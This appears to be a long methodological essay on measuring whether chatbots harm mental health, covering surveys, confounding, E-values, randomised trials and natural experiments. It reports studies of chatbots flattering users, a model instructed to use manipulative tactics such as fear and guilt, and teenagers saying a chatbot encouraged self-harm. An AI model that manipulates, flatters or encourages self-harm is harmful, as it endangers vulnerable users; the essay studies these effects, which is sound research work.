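Surveys reach far more users than case reports do, and they include people who came to no harm. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) uses survey answers given in early 2025 by 24,132 students at English schools and colleges, mostly aged 11 to 18. In the previous year, 662 of them (2.7%) had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot for mental health support. The odds of such use were 1.39 times as high (95% interval 1.09 to 1.78) among students who had ever harmed themselves as among those who had not, after adjustment for depression, anxiety, loneliness, bullying and other differences.

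That result concerns who uses chatbots, but an odds ratio is the same in both directions, so chatbot users also had about 39% higher odds of having harmed themselves. This does not show that chatbots caused the self-harm. Students reported self-harm at any time in their lives but chatbot use only in the past year, so much of the self-harm probably came first. The sample also has gaps. Schools volunteered, mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, and a quarter of the students who agreed to take part never reached the question about chatbots. The survey also missed students who were absent that day, who may include some of the most troubled.

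The pattern is similar among older students. The University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) describes a survey of 2,020 students, a quarter of whom had used generative AI for mental health support in the previous six months. Among students with very low wellbeing, more than a third had done so.

Most users say that chatbots help them. Of the English students who rated the support, 56% called it helpful and 13% unhelpful. McBain and colleagues found that 92% of young American users rated the advice at least somewhat helpful. Part of the gap probably comes from the wording, since the English students could choose "neither helpful nor unhelpful". Users can only guess, however, how they would have fared without the chatbot. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, cite a study in which 3% of student users said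 that an AI companion had prevented them from attempting suicide. They also warn that a reply may feel so supportive that a young person puts off looking for other help.

Other surveys ask about harmful replies. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, review a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7% of whom said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Just over 60% of the sample used chatbots, so if the percentage refers to everyone surveyed, nearly a quarter of users reported this. That is hard to reconcile with the audits, which found few such replies unless researchers tried to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Teenagers may try the same thing, or use companion apps with weaker safeguards. Some may also count replies that an auditor would not, or answer the question as a joke. The figure is based on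 what teenagers remember a chatbot writing and doesn't show what they did afterwards.

There is much less evidence on risk-taking. Nagata and colleagues found a study in which children who used generative AI showed more aggression and attention problems, but the study surveyed them only once. They also mention an experiment in which adolescents took more risks when an avatar encouraged them and fewer when it discouraged them. Their review has no section on alcohol or drug use.

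### A harmless chatbot with a relative risk of two

Self-selection alone can make a chatbot look dangerous. In an invented group of 10,000 adolescents, 2,000 are distressed. Half of the distressed adolescents use a chatbot, as do 15% of the rest, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Over a year, 15% of the distressed adolescents harm themselves, compared with 2% of the rest.

| Group | Users | Users who self-harm | Non-users | Non-users who self-harm |
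|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 1,000 | 150 | 1,000 | 150 |
| Not distressed | 1,200 | 24 | 6,800 | 136 |
| Everyone | 2,200 | 174 (7.9%) | 7,800 | 286 (3.7%) |

Users are about 2.2 times as likely as non-users to harm themselves. There were 174 cases among the users, and there would have been 81 at the non-users' rate. The chatbot did not cause the 93 extra cases, but a careless analyst would attribute them to it.

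Shalizi and Thomas identified the same problem in friendship networks, where the hidden trait influences who befriends whom instead of who uses a chatbot. The problem is somewhat easier to handle with chatbots, because a researcher needs to measure the trait in only one person. Within each row of the table, users and non-users have the same risk, so a survey that measured distress perfectly would find no effect.

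Real surveys measure distress with a few questions. Suppose that the questions identify 70% of the distressed adolescents and classify everyone else as not distressed. The group classified as not distressed then includes 600 distressed adolescents, half of whom use the chatbot. In the group as a whole, 4.6% of users and 2.5% of non-users harm themselves, a relative risk of 1.8. A researcher could truthfully report that the link persisted after adjustment for distress. Incomplete measurement of distress could likewise account for part or all of the 1.39 in the English survey.

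Traits other than distress could also matter. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, questioned 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had turned to AI for comfort or advice. Most were already in treatment, and their most common reason for using AI was not wanting to burden other people. The paper also cites a theory of suicide in which feeling like a burden contributes to the wish to die. If the theory is right, the same feeling leads people to use chatbots and puts them at risk of suicide.

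Etienne Brisson, the founder of the Human Line Project, told Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, that only about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis had begun with someone looking for therapy. This is a reasonable argument against the idea that people simply bring their problems to a chatbot. But a practical reason for starting a conversation doesn't show that the person was well, since someone who is already sleeping badly and becoming manic may open ChatGPT to work on a business plan. Brisson also acknowledges that the project's cases are not a representative sample.

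Self-selection can also make chatbots look beneficial. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who did not. Older people who try new technology may be healthier and more outgoing to begin with. But among those who used AI for companionship, people who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier.

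The purpose of use matters among younger people too. In the earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), more intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being, but use for companionship was associated with lower well-being. Nagata and colleagues report a similar pattern for depression, which was associated with using AI for companionship but not for learning. These findings make it unlikely that every kind of chatbot use is harmful, but they don't show whether using chatbots for companionship harms people or whether unhappy people are more likely to use them that way.

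### Following the same people

A researcher who surveys the same people more than once can at least see what changed first. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. Well-being was a score based on six statements about matters such as loneliness and satisfaction with life. In simplified form, their main equation is

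well-being at follow-up = *a* × earlier well-being + *b* × current chatbot use + *c* × earlier chatbot use + age, gender and other differences.

If chatbot use at the start of the year had a lasting effect of its own, *c* should differ from zero. For all three measures of use, *c* was between −0.03 and −0.04 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues did find a small indirect link. People who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to still use them heavily a year later, and heavy users at follow-up had lower well-being. Multiplying the two associations gave a statistically significant indirect effect, between −0.02 and −0.03 standard deviations.

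The second half of that indirect link is based on chatbot use and well-being measured in the same survey. Someone who lost a job ten months into the study, became unhappy and then began talking to Character.AI every night would make *b* more negative, even though the unhappiness came first. Zhang and colleagues also found that heavier users spent less time with other people, and that this accounted for most of the link with well-being. They measured that time only at follow-up, so the order of events is uncertain there too. Although the study is longitudinal, its evidence for harm comes mostly from the second survey.

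The study also lost 63% of its participants, largely because they had left the website where Zhang and colleagues recruited them. Those who returned had lower well-being at the start than those who did not, and had used chatbots less intensively. Simply comparing the two surveys' averages could therefore suggest that users had become unhappier even if nobody had changed. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had measured, but acknowledge that unmeasured ones may remain. Dropout matters even more in a study of serious harm, because someone who has died or is in hospital cannot complete the second survey.

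More frequent surveys make it easier to tell which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, by Folk and Dunn (2026), surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not significantly predict a decline in connection, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

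In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn argues that the effects probably run in both directions. That may be right, but the evidence for harm depends on which measure is used. The broader measure is more stable and may have missed a small change over a few months, while a single question is more sensitive to passing moods and may have picked up something temporary. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions, whereas The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) states in its headline that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier".

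A study of Chinese adolescents supports reverse causation more clearly. Nagata and colleagues report that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, partly because distressed adolescents wanted escape and company, but dependence on AI did not predict worse mental health. Across the studies they reviewed, symptoms predicted later chatbot use more consistently than chatbot use predicted later symptoms.

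None of these three studies measured self-harm as an outcome. Zuromski and colleagues, who work for the American crisis service Crisis Text Line, wrote in August 2026 that no study had followed young people over time to see how chatbots affect their risk of suicide. Sample size is one difficulty, because at the overall rate in the invented example, about 20 people in a group of 439 would harm themselves in a year, too few to detect a moderate effect. At the worldwide suicide rate, the same group would have about one suicide every 25 years.

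Zuromski and colleagues suggest studying adolescents at much higher risk, such as patients from a psychiatric ward. Participants would answer short questions on their phones several times a day about their mood, any suicidal thoughts and whom or what they had turned to for support. They could also share their chat records, or use a version of a chatbot that the researchers run. The researchers could then see whether a suicidal thought came before or after a conversation, which they cannot learn from a yearly survey.

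### When the replies depend on the user

Even when a harmful reply is known to have come before self-harm, mirroring could explain the link between them. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, people who had thought about suicide in the past year reported more replies that facilitated harm than other participants did. Such replies may have made people suicidal. But suicidal people also write different things to chatbots, and a chatbot that mirrors its user's mood will answer them differently. The user's state would then be a common cause of the harmful reply and any later self-harm.

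Suppose the chatbot in the invented example of 2,200 users sends hopeless replies to 400 of the 1,000 distressed users and to 100 of the 1,200 others, and that these replies still have no effect. Of the 500 users who receive hopeless replies, 62 (12.4%) harm themselves, compared with 112 (6.6%) of the other 1,700. Hopeless replies therefore appear to almost double the risk, even though everyone in the comparison uses the same chatbot. Limiting a study to users avoids the question of why some people use chatbots, but researchers must still account for why users receive different replies.

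Measuring distress at the start of the study would help less with this problem than with self-selection, because a chatbot responds to what the user writes at the time, and a questionnaire from months earlier is a poor guide to that. Chat logs are better because they contain the user's messages as well as the replies. Still, two people can type the same sentence in very different states of mind, and earlier messages may have influenced the chatbot in ways that a simple summary of the log misses.

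Another difficulty arises if the replies do have an effect. Suppose a reply on Monday makes a girl more hopeless on Tuesday. Her hopelessness then draws a worse reply from the chatbot and also makes her more likely to harm herself. A researcher estimating the effect of Tuesday's reply has to adjust for how she felt that day, but that adjustment hides the harm Monday's reply did by making her more hopeless. An ordinary regression will therefore be wrong with or without the adjustment. The epidemiologist James Robins developed methods that estimate the effects of both replies correctly, but they require a good measurement of the user's state before every reply.

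*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* suggests that overly agreeable replies can keep people talking in a feedback loop. If so, the number of hours someone spends with a chatbot depends partly on how it has already affected their state of mind, which makes a graph of harm against hours of use very hard to interpret.

### Partial remedies

Researchers can remove some of these biases without an experiment, provided they are willing to make other assumptions.

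Comparing people with their own earlier state controls for everything about them that stays the same, such as their genes, childhood and lasting personality, whether or not it has been measured. But it assumes that nothing else relevant changed when their chatbot use did. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, describe a 30-year-old software developer who began to confide in a chatbot about her marriage. Over several months, her use grew from occasional to several hours a day, and she came to believe that her husband was secretly writing the replies. She had become far more ill as her use increased, but she was also caring for a toddler with repeated infections, under pressure to return to a demanding job and sleeping very little. Treuer and Incze add that heavy use may be an early sign of psychosis rather than a cause.

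Folk and Dunn tried to account for such changes by recording major events, such as break-ups and moves to a new home. That helps with events a survey can list, but a depression that develops slowly has no clear date to record. Researchers can also follow similar people who did not take up a chatbot over the same period, as in the study of Reddit posts described in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. When someone has died, there is no later state to compare, but a researcher could check whether the person used the chatbot more on their last day than on earlier days. This check fails if a crisis itself leads people to use a chatbot more, which seems likely.

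Researchers can also compare users and non-users on an outcome that the chatbot could not have affected. Self-harm before first using a chatbot is probably the most useful. In the zero-effect example, if the adolescents' distress had already lasted a year, future users would have had about 2.2 times the non-users' rate of self-harm in the year before any of them used the chatbot. This would show that the later ratio of 2.2 came from self-selection. If the ratio had instead risen from 2.2 to 3.3, dividing 3.3 by 2.2 would give a rough estimate that the chatbot multiplied the rate of self-harm by 1.5.

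That division works only if self-selection was equally strong in both years. If people tend to start using chatbots just as their lives get worse, the ratio will rise even if the chatbot has no effect. Broken legs would also be a poor choice of outcome because they have little to do with distress, so users and non-users could break their legs equally often while differing greatly in their underlying risk of self-harm.

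Researchers can avoid some errors by designing an observational study as if it were a trial. They first describe a trial that would answer the question, specifying who could enter, what each group would do, when follow-up would begin and which outcomes would count. They then follow this plan as closely as possible with people who choose for themselves whether to use a chatbot. For instance, they might take adolescents who have never used an AI companion, note which of them start in a given month, and count self-harm in both groups from then on.

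Zhang and colleagues recruited only people who had used Character.AI for over a month, and about half had used it for more than a year. The sample may have excluded people whom the chatbot harmed early, because anyone who tried it, felt worse and stopped in the first few weeks was not eligible. A trial would have counted them, and so would an observational study that followed people from the day they started. But an observational study does not assign chatbot use at random, so the researcher still has to assume that it has measured every important difference between those who start and those who do not. The Facebook experiment suggests that adjusting for age and sex would be far from enough, and that adjusting for records of similar past behaviour would help much more.

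If some hidden difference remains, one can ask how strong it would have to be to explain the result. VanderWeele, who tested the Framingham findings in this way, later devised a simple measure of it with the statistician Peng Ding, called the E-value. Suppose that a hidden trait makes self-harm *g* times as likely and is *h* times as common among chatbot users as among non-users. The largest relative risk that it can produce by itself is

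*gh* / (*g* + *h* − 1).

The E-value is the answer when *g* and *h* are equal. Setting both to E and solving for the observed relative risk, RR, gives

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

With a relative risk of 2, a trait could explain the whole result if it made self-harm about 3.4 (2 + √2) times as likely and was about 3.4 times as common among users as among non-users, but not if both figures were lower.

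In the zero-effect example, the relative risk of 2.2 has an E-value of about 3.7. Distress made self-harm 7.5 times as likely, and distress was 3.5 times as common among users (45%) as among non-users (13%). Although 3.5 is below the E-value, the association between distress and self-harm is strong enough to make up for it. A possible confounder therefore can't be ruled out just because one of its two associations is below the E-value.

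The English survey's odds ratio of 1.39 has an E-value of only 2.1, or 1.4 at the lower end of the confidence interval. A fairly modest hidden difference between students who had harmed themselves and those who had not could therefore account for the association. These E-values treat the odds ratio as a relative risk, which is reasonable because so few students used chatbots for support.

Whether an E-value of 3.4 is reassuring depends on what the study has already taken into account. If the researchers had adjusted only for age and sex, ordinary distress could easily be strong enough to explain the result. If they had also measured distress, earlier self-harm and recent crises well, it would be much harder to think of another trait that strong. An E-value also does not account for reverse causation. If adolescents often turned to a chatbot because they had just harmed themselves, a survey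 might find a relative risk of 10 and an E-value of 19.5 even if the chatbot had harmed nobody.

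## Randomised experiments with chatbots

Random assignment removes the self-selection that surveys cannot fully remove. Thousands of people have taken part in trials that assigned them a chatbot to talk to. These trials measured outcomes such as loneliness, attachment, opinions and donations, but not self-harm or drug use.

### Trials lasting several weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which American adults were paid to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a way of talking (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the trial.

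The groups differed very little. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people who used either voice finished 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who typed, after adjustment for the time they spent talking. People assigned personal topics finished 0.03 points lonelier than people who chose their own. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT itself made anyone more or less lonely. Loneliness and contact with other people fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

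People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial, even after adjustment for their scores at the start. But the researchers did not randomise the amount of use. They asked everyone to use it for five minutes a day, and participants chose to spend anywhere from one minute to almost 28 on average. This finding is therefore observational, although it comes from a randomised trial, and the paper's heading that daily use "impacts" loneliness is too strong.

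Adjusting for time spent with the chatbot also weakens the comparison between voice and text. People used voice for about six minutes a day and text for a little over four, so someone who used the chatbot for six minutes was typical of the voice groups but keener than most of the text group. If keen users tend to be lonelier, comparing people with equal times will make text look worse even when voice has no benefit. Comparing the groups as the researchers assigned them would avoid this bias. The study also lost many participants, so the people who stayed in each group may no longer have been alike.

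In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults either to chat with the AI companion Replika or to play word games without a chatbot, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

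The trial had about 90 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, and it does not rule out a smaller effect. Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships. However, the trial did not randomise how humanlike Replika seemed, and the measure of impact counted both helpful and harmful impacts.

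The strongest design so far randomised how warmly the chatbot behaved. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its replies in a chosen direction. They varied the size of the push to make five versions of one model, from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for four weeks of short conversations every weekday, and 89% completed the trial. Each version still responded to what its user wrote, but unhappy users were as likely to get one version as another, so mirroring cannot explain an average difference between the groups.

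People felt about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale at the end of conversations with the warm versions than with the cold ones, and about 10 points better understood. They were most attached to moderately warm versions. Users found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth, while sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve psychosocial health. A single-session experiment would have overestimated the appeal of warmth and missed the growth in attachment.

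Flattery has small effects of a similar kind. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. They either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot for the study. People with the flattering version were less satisfied with their social contacts afterwards than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with others. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single flattering conversation left people feeling more strongly that they had talked their problem through enough. A suicidal person who felt the same might be less likely to tell a friend, but nobody has tested that.

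### Opinions, intentions and actions

Shorter experiments test whether a conversation can change what someone thinks or does. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received flattering replies about a personal conflict became more certain they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. However, people may not act on these intentions.

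The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured actions as well as opinions in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each person considered a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. One group read cards that favoured one side. The other two discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. For one of these two groups, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt.

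Participants could then sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and could give up part of a small bonus to back their choice. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious. The table compares the two versions of the chatbot with the cards.

| Subject | Strengthened an opinion | Reversed an opinion | Petition or adviser | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions did so more often | Both more often | Both more often | No clear difference |
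| Finance | Both more often | Both more often | No clear difference | Both more often |
| Health | Version without manipulative tactics less often | Manipulative version more often | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The weak results for health are only mildly reassuring. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the model less engaging on health, but they also found that the health cards were unusually persuasive, which left less room for the chatbot to do better. The comparison is between a conversation and one-sided reading, so it does not measure a chatbot's effect relative to no persuasion.

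In the policy experiments, instructing the chatbot to manipulate people raised the share of its replies containing manipulative tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make it significantly more effective. Counting such replies would therefore have been a poor way to estimate how many people the chatbot influenced.

Chatbots can have large effects on easy actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Some talked for about seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade them to sign a real petition, while the control group talked with a chatbot about a neutral topic. Persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address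 on a separate website. Persuasion had a smaller effect on donations, raising them by about 5% of a small bonus. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI did better than professional canvassers at changing attitudes and at getting people to give to charity.

A chatbot that is only asked for advice may have much less effect. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants knew that if they won, the researchers would split real money as they had chosen. Before deciding, they discussed the choice with ChatGPT, discussed it with another participant, or received no advice. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice, and the differences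 were not statistically significant. The study had 572 participants, about 150 of whom acted as advisers. Its figures imply a 95% interval for the effect of AI advice, compared with none, from about £10 less to £1 more, so the experiment does not rule out a reduction of up to a third.

Nobody had told this chatbot to raise or lower donations, and it affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the same model directly how it would split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. The chatbot was mirroring its users, which makes the null result unsurprising, because an adviser that adopts people's plans gives them little reason to change.

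Chatbots have also failed to change an established habit. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with seven Reddit communities and recruited 893 people who had recently posted insults, threats or similar comments. They assigned the participants to a control group or to one of five chatbots, which used approaches such as telling stories, appealing to the community's norms or encouraging reflection. People reflected on their behaviour in about a fifth of the conversations and were hostile in about a fifth. Over the next month, none of the chatbots significantly changed toxic posting compared with the control group. The experiment ran in 2023 and 2024, so newer models might do better.

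### Tests of risk-taking

Researchers often measure risk-taking with a balloon game. Each key press inflates a virtual balloon and earns points, but the balloon may burst at any moment. In an experiment by Hanoch and colleagues (2021), students played alone, beside a silent robot, or beside a robot that urged them to continue. *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the group with the encouraging robot took more risks than the other two. This was an early sign that a machine's encouragement can affect behaviour, but the robot used fixed phrases and the players risked only a small reward.

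Di Dio and colleagues tried the same game with 113 adolescents, mostly aged about 17, using avatars on a screen instead of a robot. The group that an avatar encouraged pressed the key about 1,202 times on average, compared with 1,204 when playing alone. The group that an avatar told to be careful went from 1,158 presses to 1,042, a fall of 10%. This seems to be the experiment that Nagata and colleagues summarised as showing that encouragement increased risk-taking. The encouraged group did take more risks than the discouraged group, but mainly because the warnings reduced risk-taking.

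A later robot study, *Customisation’s impact on strengthening affective bonds and decision-making with socially assistive robots*, found that 56 people played a game differently with a robot than without one. However, everyone played without the robot first, so practice could explain the change. The study also compared people who had customised their robot with people who had not, and found no significant difference.

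The closest test with a language model is the finance part of the Google DeepMind study. People could stake a bonus, believing they might double it or lose half, and more did so after talking to Gemini than after reading the cards. But Gemini promoted the safer fund to some people and the riskier fund to others, and the main results combine the two groups. These results show that a chatbot can influence a small gamble, but not how much more risk people take when it encourages them to.

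### Why the results differ

Some of the difference is due to how demanding the actions are. Signing a petition takes a minute, whereas giving away part of £97 costs money and giving up a way of talking online takes repeated effort. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the actions they measured as relatively undemanding, and they do not know whether the effects would extend to matters such as vaccination or diet. Self-harm is even less like signing a petition, but people sometimes act on a suicidal impulse within minutes, so a brief influence could still matter.

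The results may also depend on when behaviour is measured. Participants could sign the petition immediately after the conversation, whereas Foote and colleagues counted comments for a month. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) assigned 200 Americans to discuss somebody else's dilemma with one of three chatbots or to read a fixed text. The conversations moved people's stated values towards personal interests by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, but the shift had almost disappeared by the next task, which involved no chatbot. The effect of nightly conversations may therefore be hard to predict from the effect of one. Repeated conversations could renew an influence before it faded, or they could gradually lose their appeal, as those with the warm chatbots did.

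People also respond differently depending on what they already want. The petition chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but prompted action mainly among those who had. If self-harm worked the same way, a chatbot would be more dangerous to people already thinking about it than to people who had never considered it. This is only a hypothesis, since the evidence concerns petitions, but it is a good reason not to rely on trials of people with no thoughts of self-harm. Foote and colleagues instead tried to talk people out of something they already did, and the conversations tended to go worse with people who had been more hostile beforehand.

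How much bad advice influences people may also depend on whether they can find out that it is bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people reasoning questions and an AI assistant that argued for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. Without this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time. Someone who asks a chatbot whether their family would be better off without them doesn't get such feedback.

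### When a surrogate outcome misleads

Most of these experiments rely on surrogate outcomes, such as loneliness or opinions. A surrogate is useful if a change in it reliably predicts a change in the harm. In medicine, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack proved to be a poor surrogate for death. Doctors used to treat them with certain drugs because they predicted death. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but a large trial in the late 1980s found that the drugs increased deaths.

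Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight ways of persuading people and found that supplying facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but among the worst at producing signatures. Effects on opinion and on signing were not significantly correlated across the eight strategies, or across 15 combinations of model and conversation in their other experiment. With so few data points, however, both analyses could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The results therefore show that opinion change is unproven as a substitute measure for action, but not that the two are unrelated.

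Reported actions are better evidence than intentions, but they can also mislead. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. People may remember following advice when they would have done the same thing anyway. Researchers can avoid that problem by directly observing outcomes in a group that receives the advice and a group that doesn't.

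An average can hide harm even when the surrogate is good. Suppose a chatbot lowers the loneliness of 950 out of 1,000 lonely people by 0.1 points and raises that of the other 50 by 0.5 points. Average loneliness falls by 0.07 points, so a trial would show a benefit. But if those 50 are the people most likely to harm themselves, the chatbot could still increase self-harm. Loneliness is reasonable to measure in its own right, but a small average improvement in it is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe.

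A surrogate measure can also make a chatbot look more harmful than it is. People may feel sad when a conversation ends because they are unhealthily dependent on the chatbot, or just because something pleasant has stopped. Nobody has shown how much an increase of 6 points changes anyone's risk of harm. To validate such a measure, researchers would need to record both the measure and the harm in the same studies, and check that chatbots that raise one also raise the other.

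### People missing from the trials

An ethics committee may reasonably ask researchers to exclude people with recent suicidal thoughts. But if chatbots harm mainly those people, a trial without them can miss the harm, however many participants it has. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people in a population of 10,000 are at high risk, and that a chatbot raises their rate of self-harm from 10% to 15% but leaves the rate among the other 9,000 at 1%.

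| Group | Cases without the chatbot | Cases with the chatbot | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Everyone else | 90 | 90 | 1.0 |
| Whole population | 190 | 240 | 1.26 |

A trial that excluded the high-risk group would correctly estimate a relative risk of 1.0 for its participants, but that figure would be wrong for the whole population, in which the chatbot causes 50 extra cases.

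Trials can unintentionally exclude vulnerable people. Fang and colleagues removed anyone who missed the daily task for three consecutive days in a week, which someone in a crisis might do. Their participants were adults with an average age of 40, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. Fang and colleagues also gave participants information about mental health support at the end of every survey, and Kirk and colleagues monitored theirs continuously. Such precautions are right, but they may prevent some of the harm that would occur when people use the same chatbot on their own.

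Participants in these trials also used chatbots far less than the people in the worst cases did. Those in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged about five minutes a day, or two and a half hours in total, and their conversations contained roughly 300 messages per person. The 19 chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected from people who reported psychological harm contained more than 20,000 messages per person. A null result after two and a half hours is poor evidence about the effects of months of constant use.

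### What researchers can assign

Researchers may not assign anyone to a chatbot they expect to promote self-harm. Akbulut and colleagues state that inducing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, so their participants risked only small bonuses on invented products. But researchers can still learn about harm from trials of ways to reduce it, because some people already use such chatbots.

Comparing the present version of a chatbot with a safer one is probably the most informative option. Researchers could recruit existing users of an AI companion and randomly assign half of them to a version that, for instance, does not agree with hopeless statements and keeps encouraging contact with other people. The other half would keep the product they had already chosen. This trial would directly test whether a better design would have prevented harm, but not whether people would be better off with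 no chatbot.

A randomised trial is ethical only while there is real doubt about which version of the chatbot is better. Once good evidence shows that the safer version prevents self-harm, researchers have to offer it to everyone, so an independent committee would need to check the results during the trial and be able to stop it. Researchers would also need to provide clinical support for participants in both groups. If the outcome is as rare as suicide, the trial would need a very large number of participants.

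A pause in use tests something closer to having no chatbot. Researchers cannot force people to stop, but they can offer a random half of users a payment to do so for a month. Some will refuse, and some in the other half will stop anyway. If the offer affects people only by making them pause, and makes nobody less likely to pause, the average effect of pausing on those whom the offer persuaded is

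difference in outcome between the two halves ÷ difference in the share who paused.

Suppose that 60% of people offered money to pause do so, compared with 10% of the others, and that 8% of the first group and 10% of the second report suicidal thoughts during the month. The offer raised the share who paused by 50 percentage points and lowered the share with suicidal thoughts by 2, so pausing reduced such thoughts by 2/0.5, or 4 percentage points, among those whom the offer persuaded. Comparing everyone who paused with everyone who did not would bring back self-selection. The calculation would be wrong if the money itself made people feel better, so researchers might pay the other half the same amount for an unrelated task.

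Stopping chatbot use is different from never having started. Kirk and colleagues found that sadness at parting rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. A short pause might therefore make attached users feel worse, even if the chatbot had been harming them. Researchers would have to follow participants long enough to distinguish temporary distress from a lasting effect, and should let them resume use whenever they wish.

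Warnings are the easiest intervention to assign at random. A random half of users could see a message that the chatbot may agree with them too readily, or a reminder after an hour to contact somebody they trust. Less harm in the warned half would show that the warning worked. If harm did not differ, the result would be hard to interpret, because people may ignore a warning even when the chatbot is dangerous. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which warning people about a biased AI writing assistant did not reduce its influence on their opinions.

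Researchers can also test whether a chatbot reduces harmful behaviour, as Foote and colleagues did with toxic posting. This is much easier to justify, and a success would show that conversation with a chatbot can change such behaviour, but not that a chatbot could increase it by the same amount. In Di Dio and colleagues' balloon game, for example, telling adolescents to be careful changed what they did, while urging them on had almost no effect.

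## Natural experiments and company records

Researchers can't assign people to use a chatbot they expect to cause harm, but people's exposure changes when a service fails, a government bans it or a company withdraws a model. Such a change is a natural experiment if users do not control it and it affects only some people. Most chatbot users, however, chose to start, so their uptake is not a natural experiment.

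### Replika users on Reddit

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared everything 3,451 people posted on Reddit in the year before their first post in any Replika forum with everything they posted in the year after it. They found these people by searching the main Replika forum for posts from January 2023 to February 2025 that contained "my Replika" or "my Rep".

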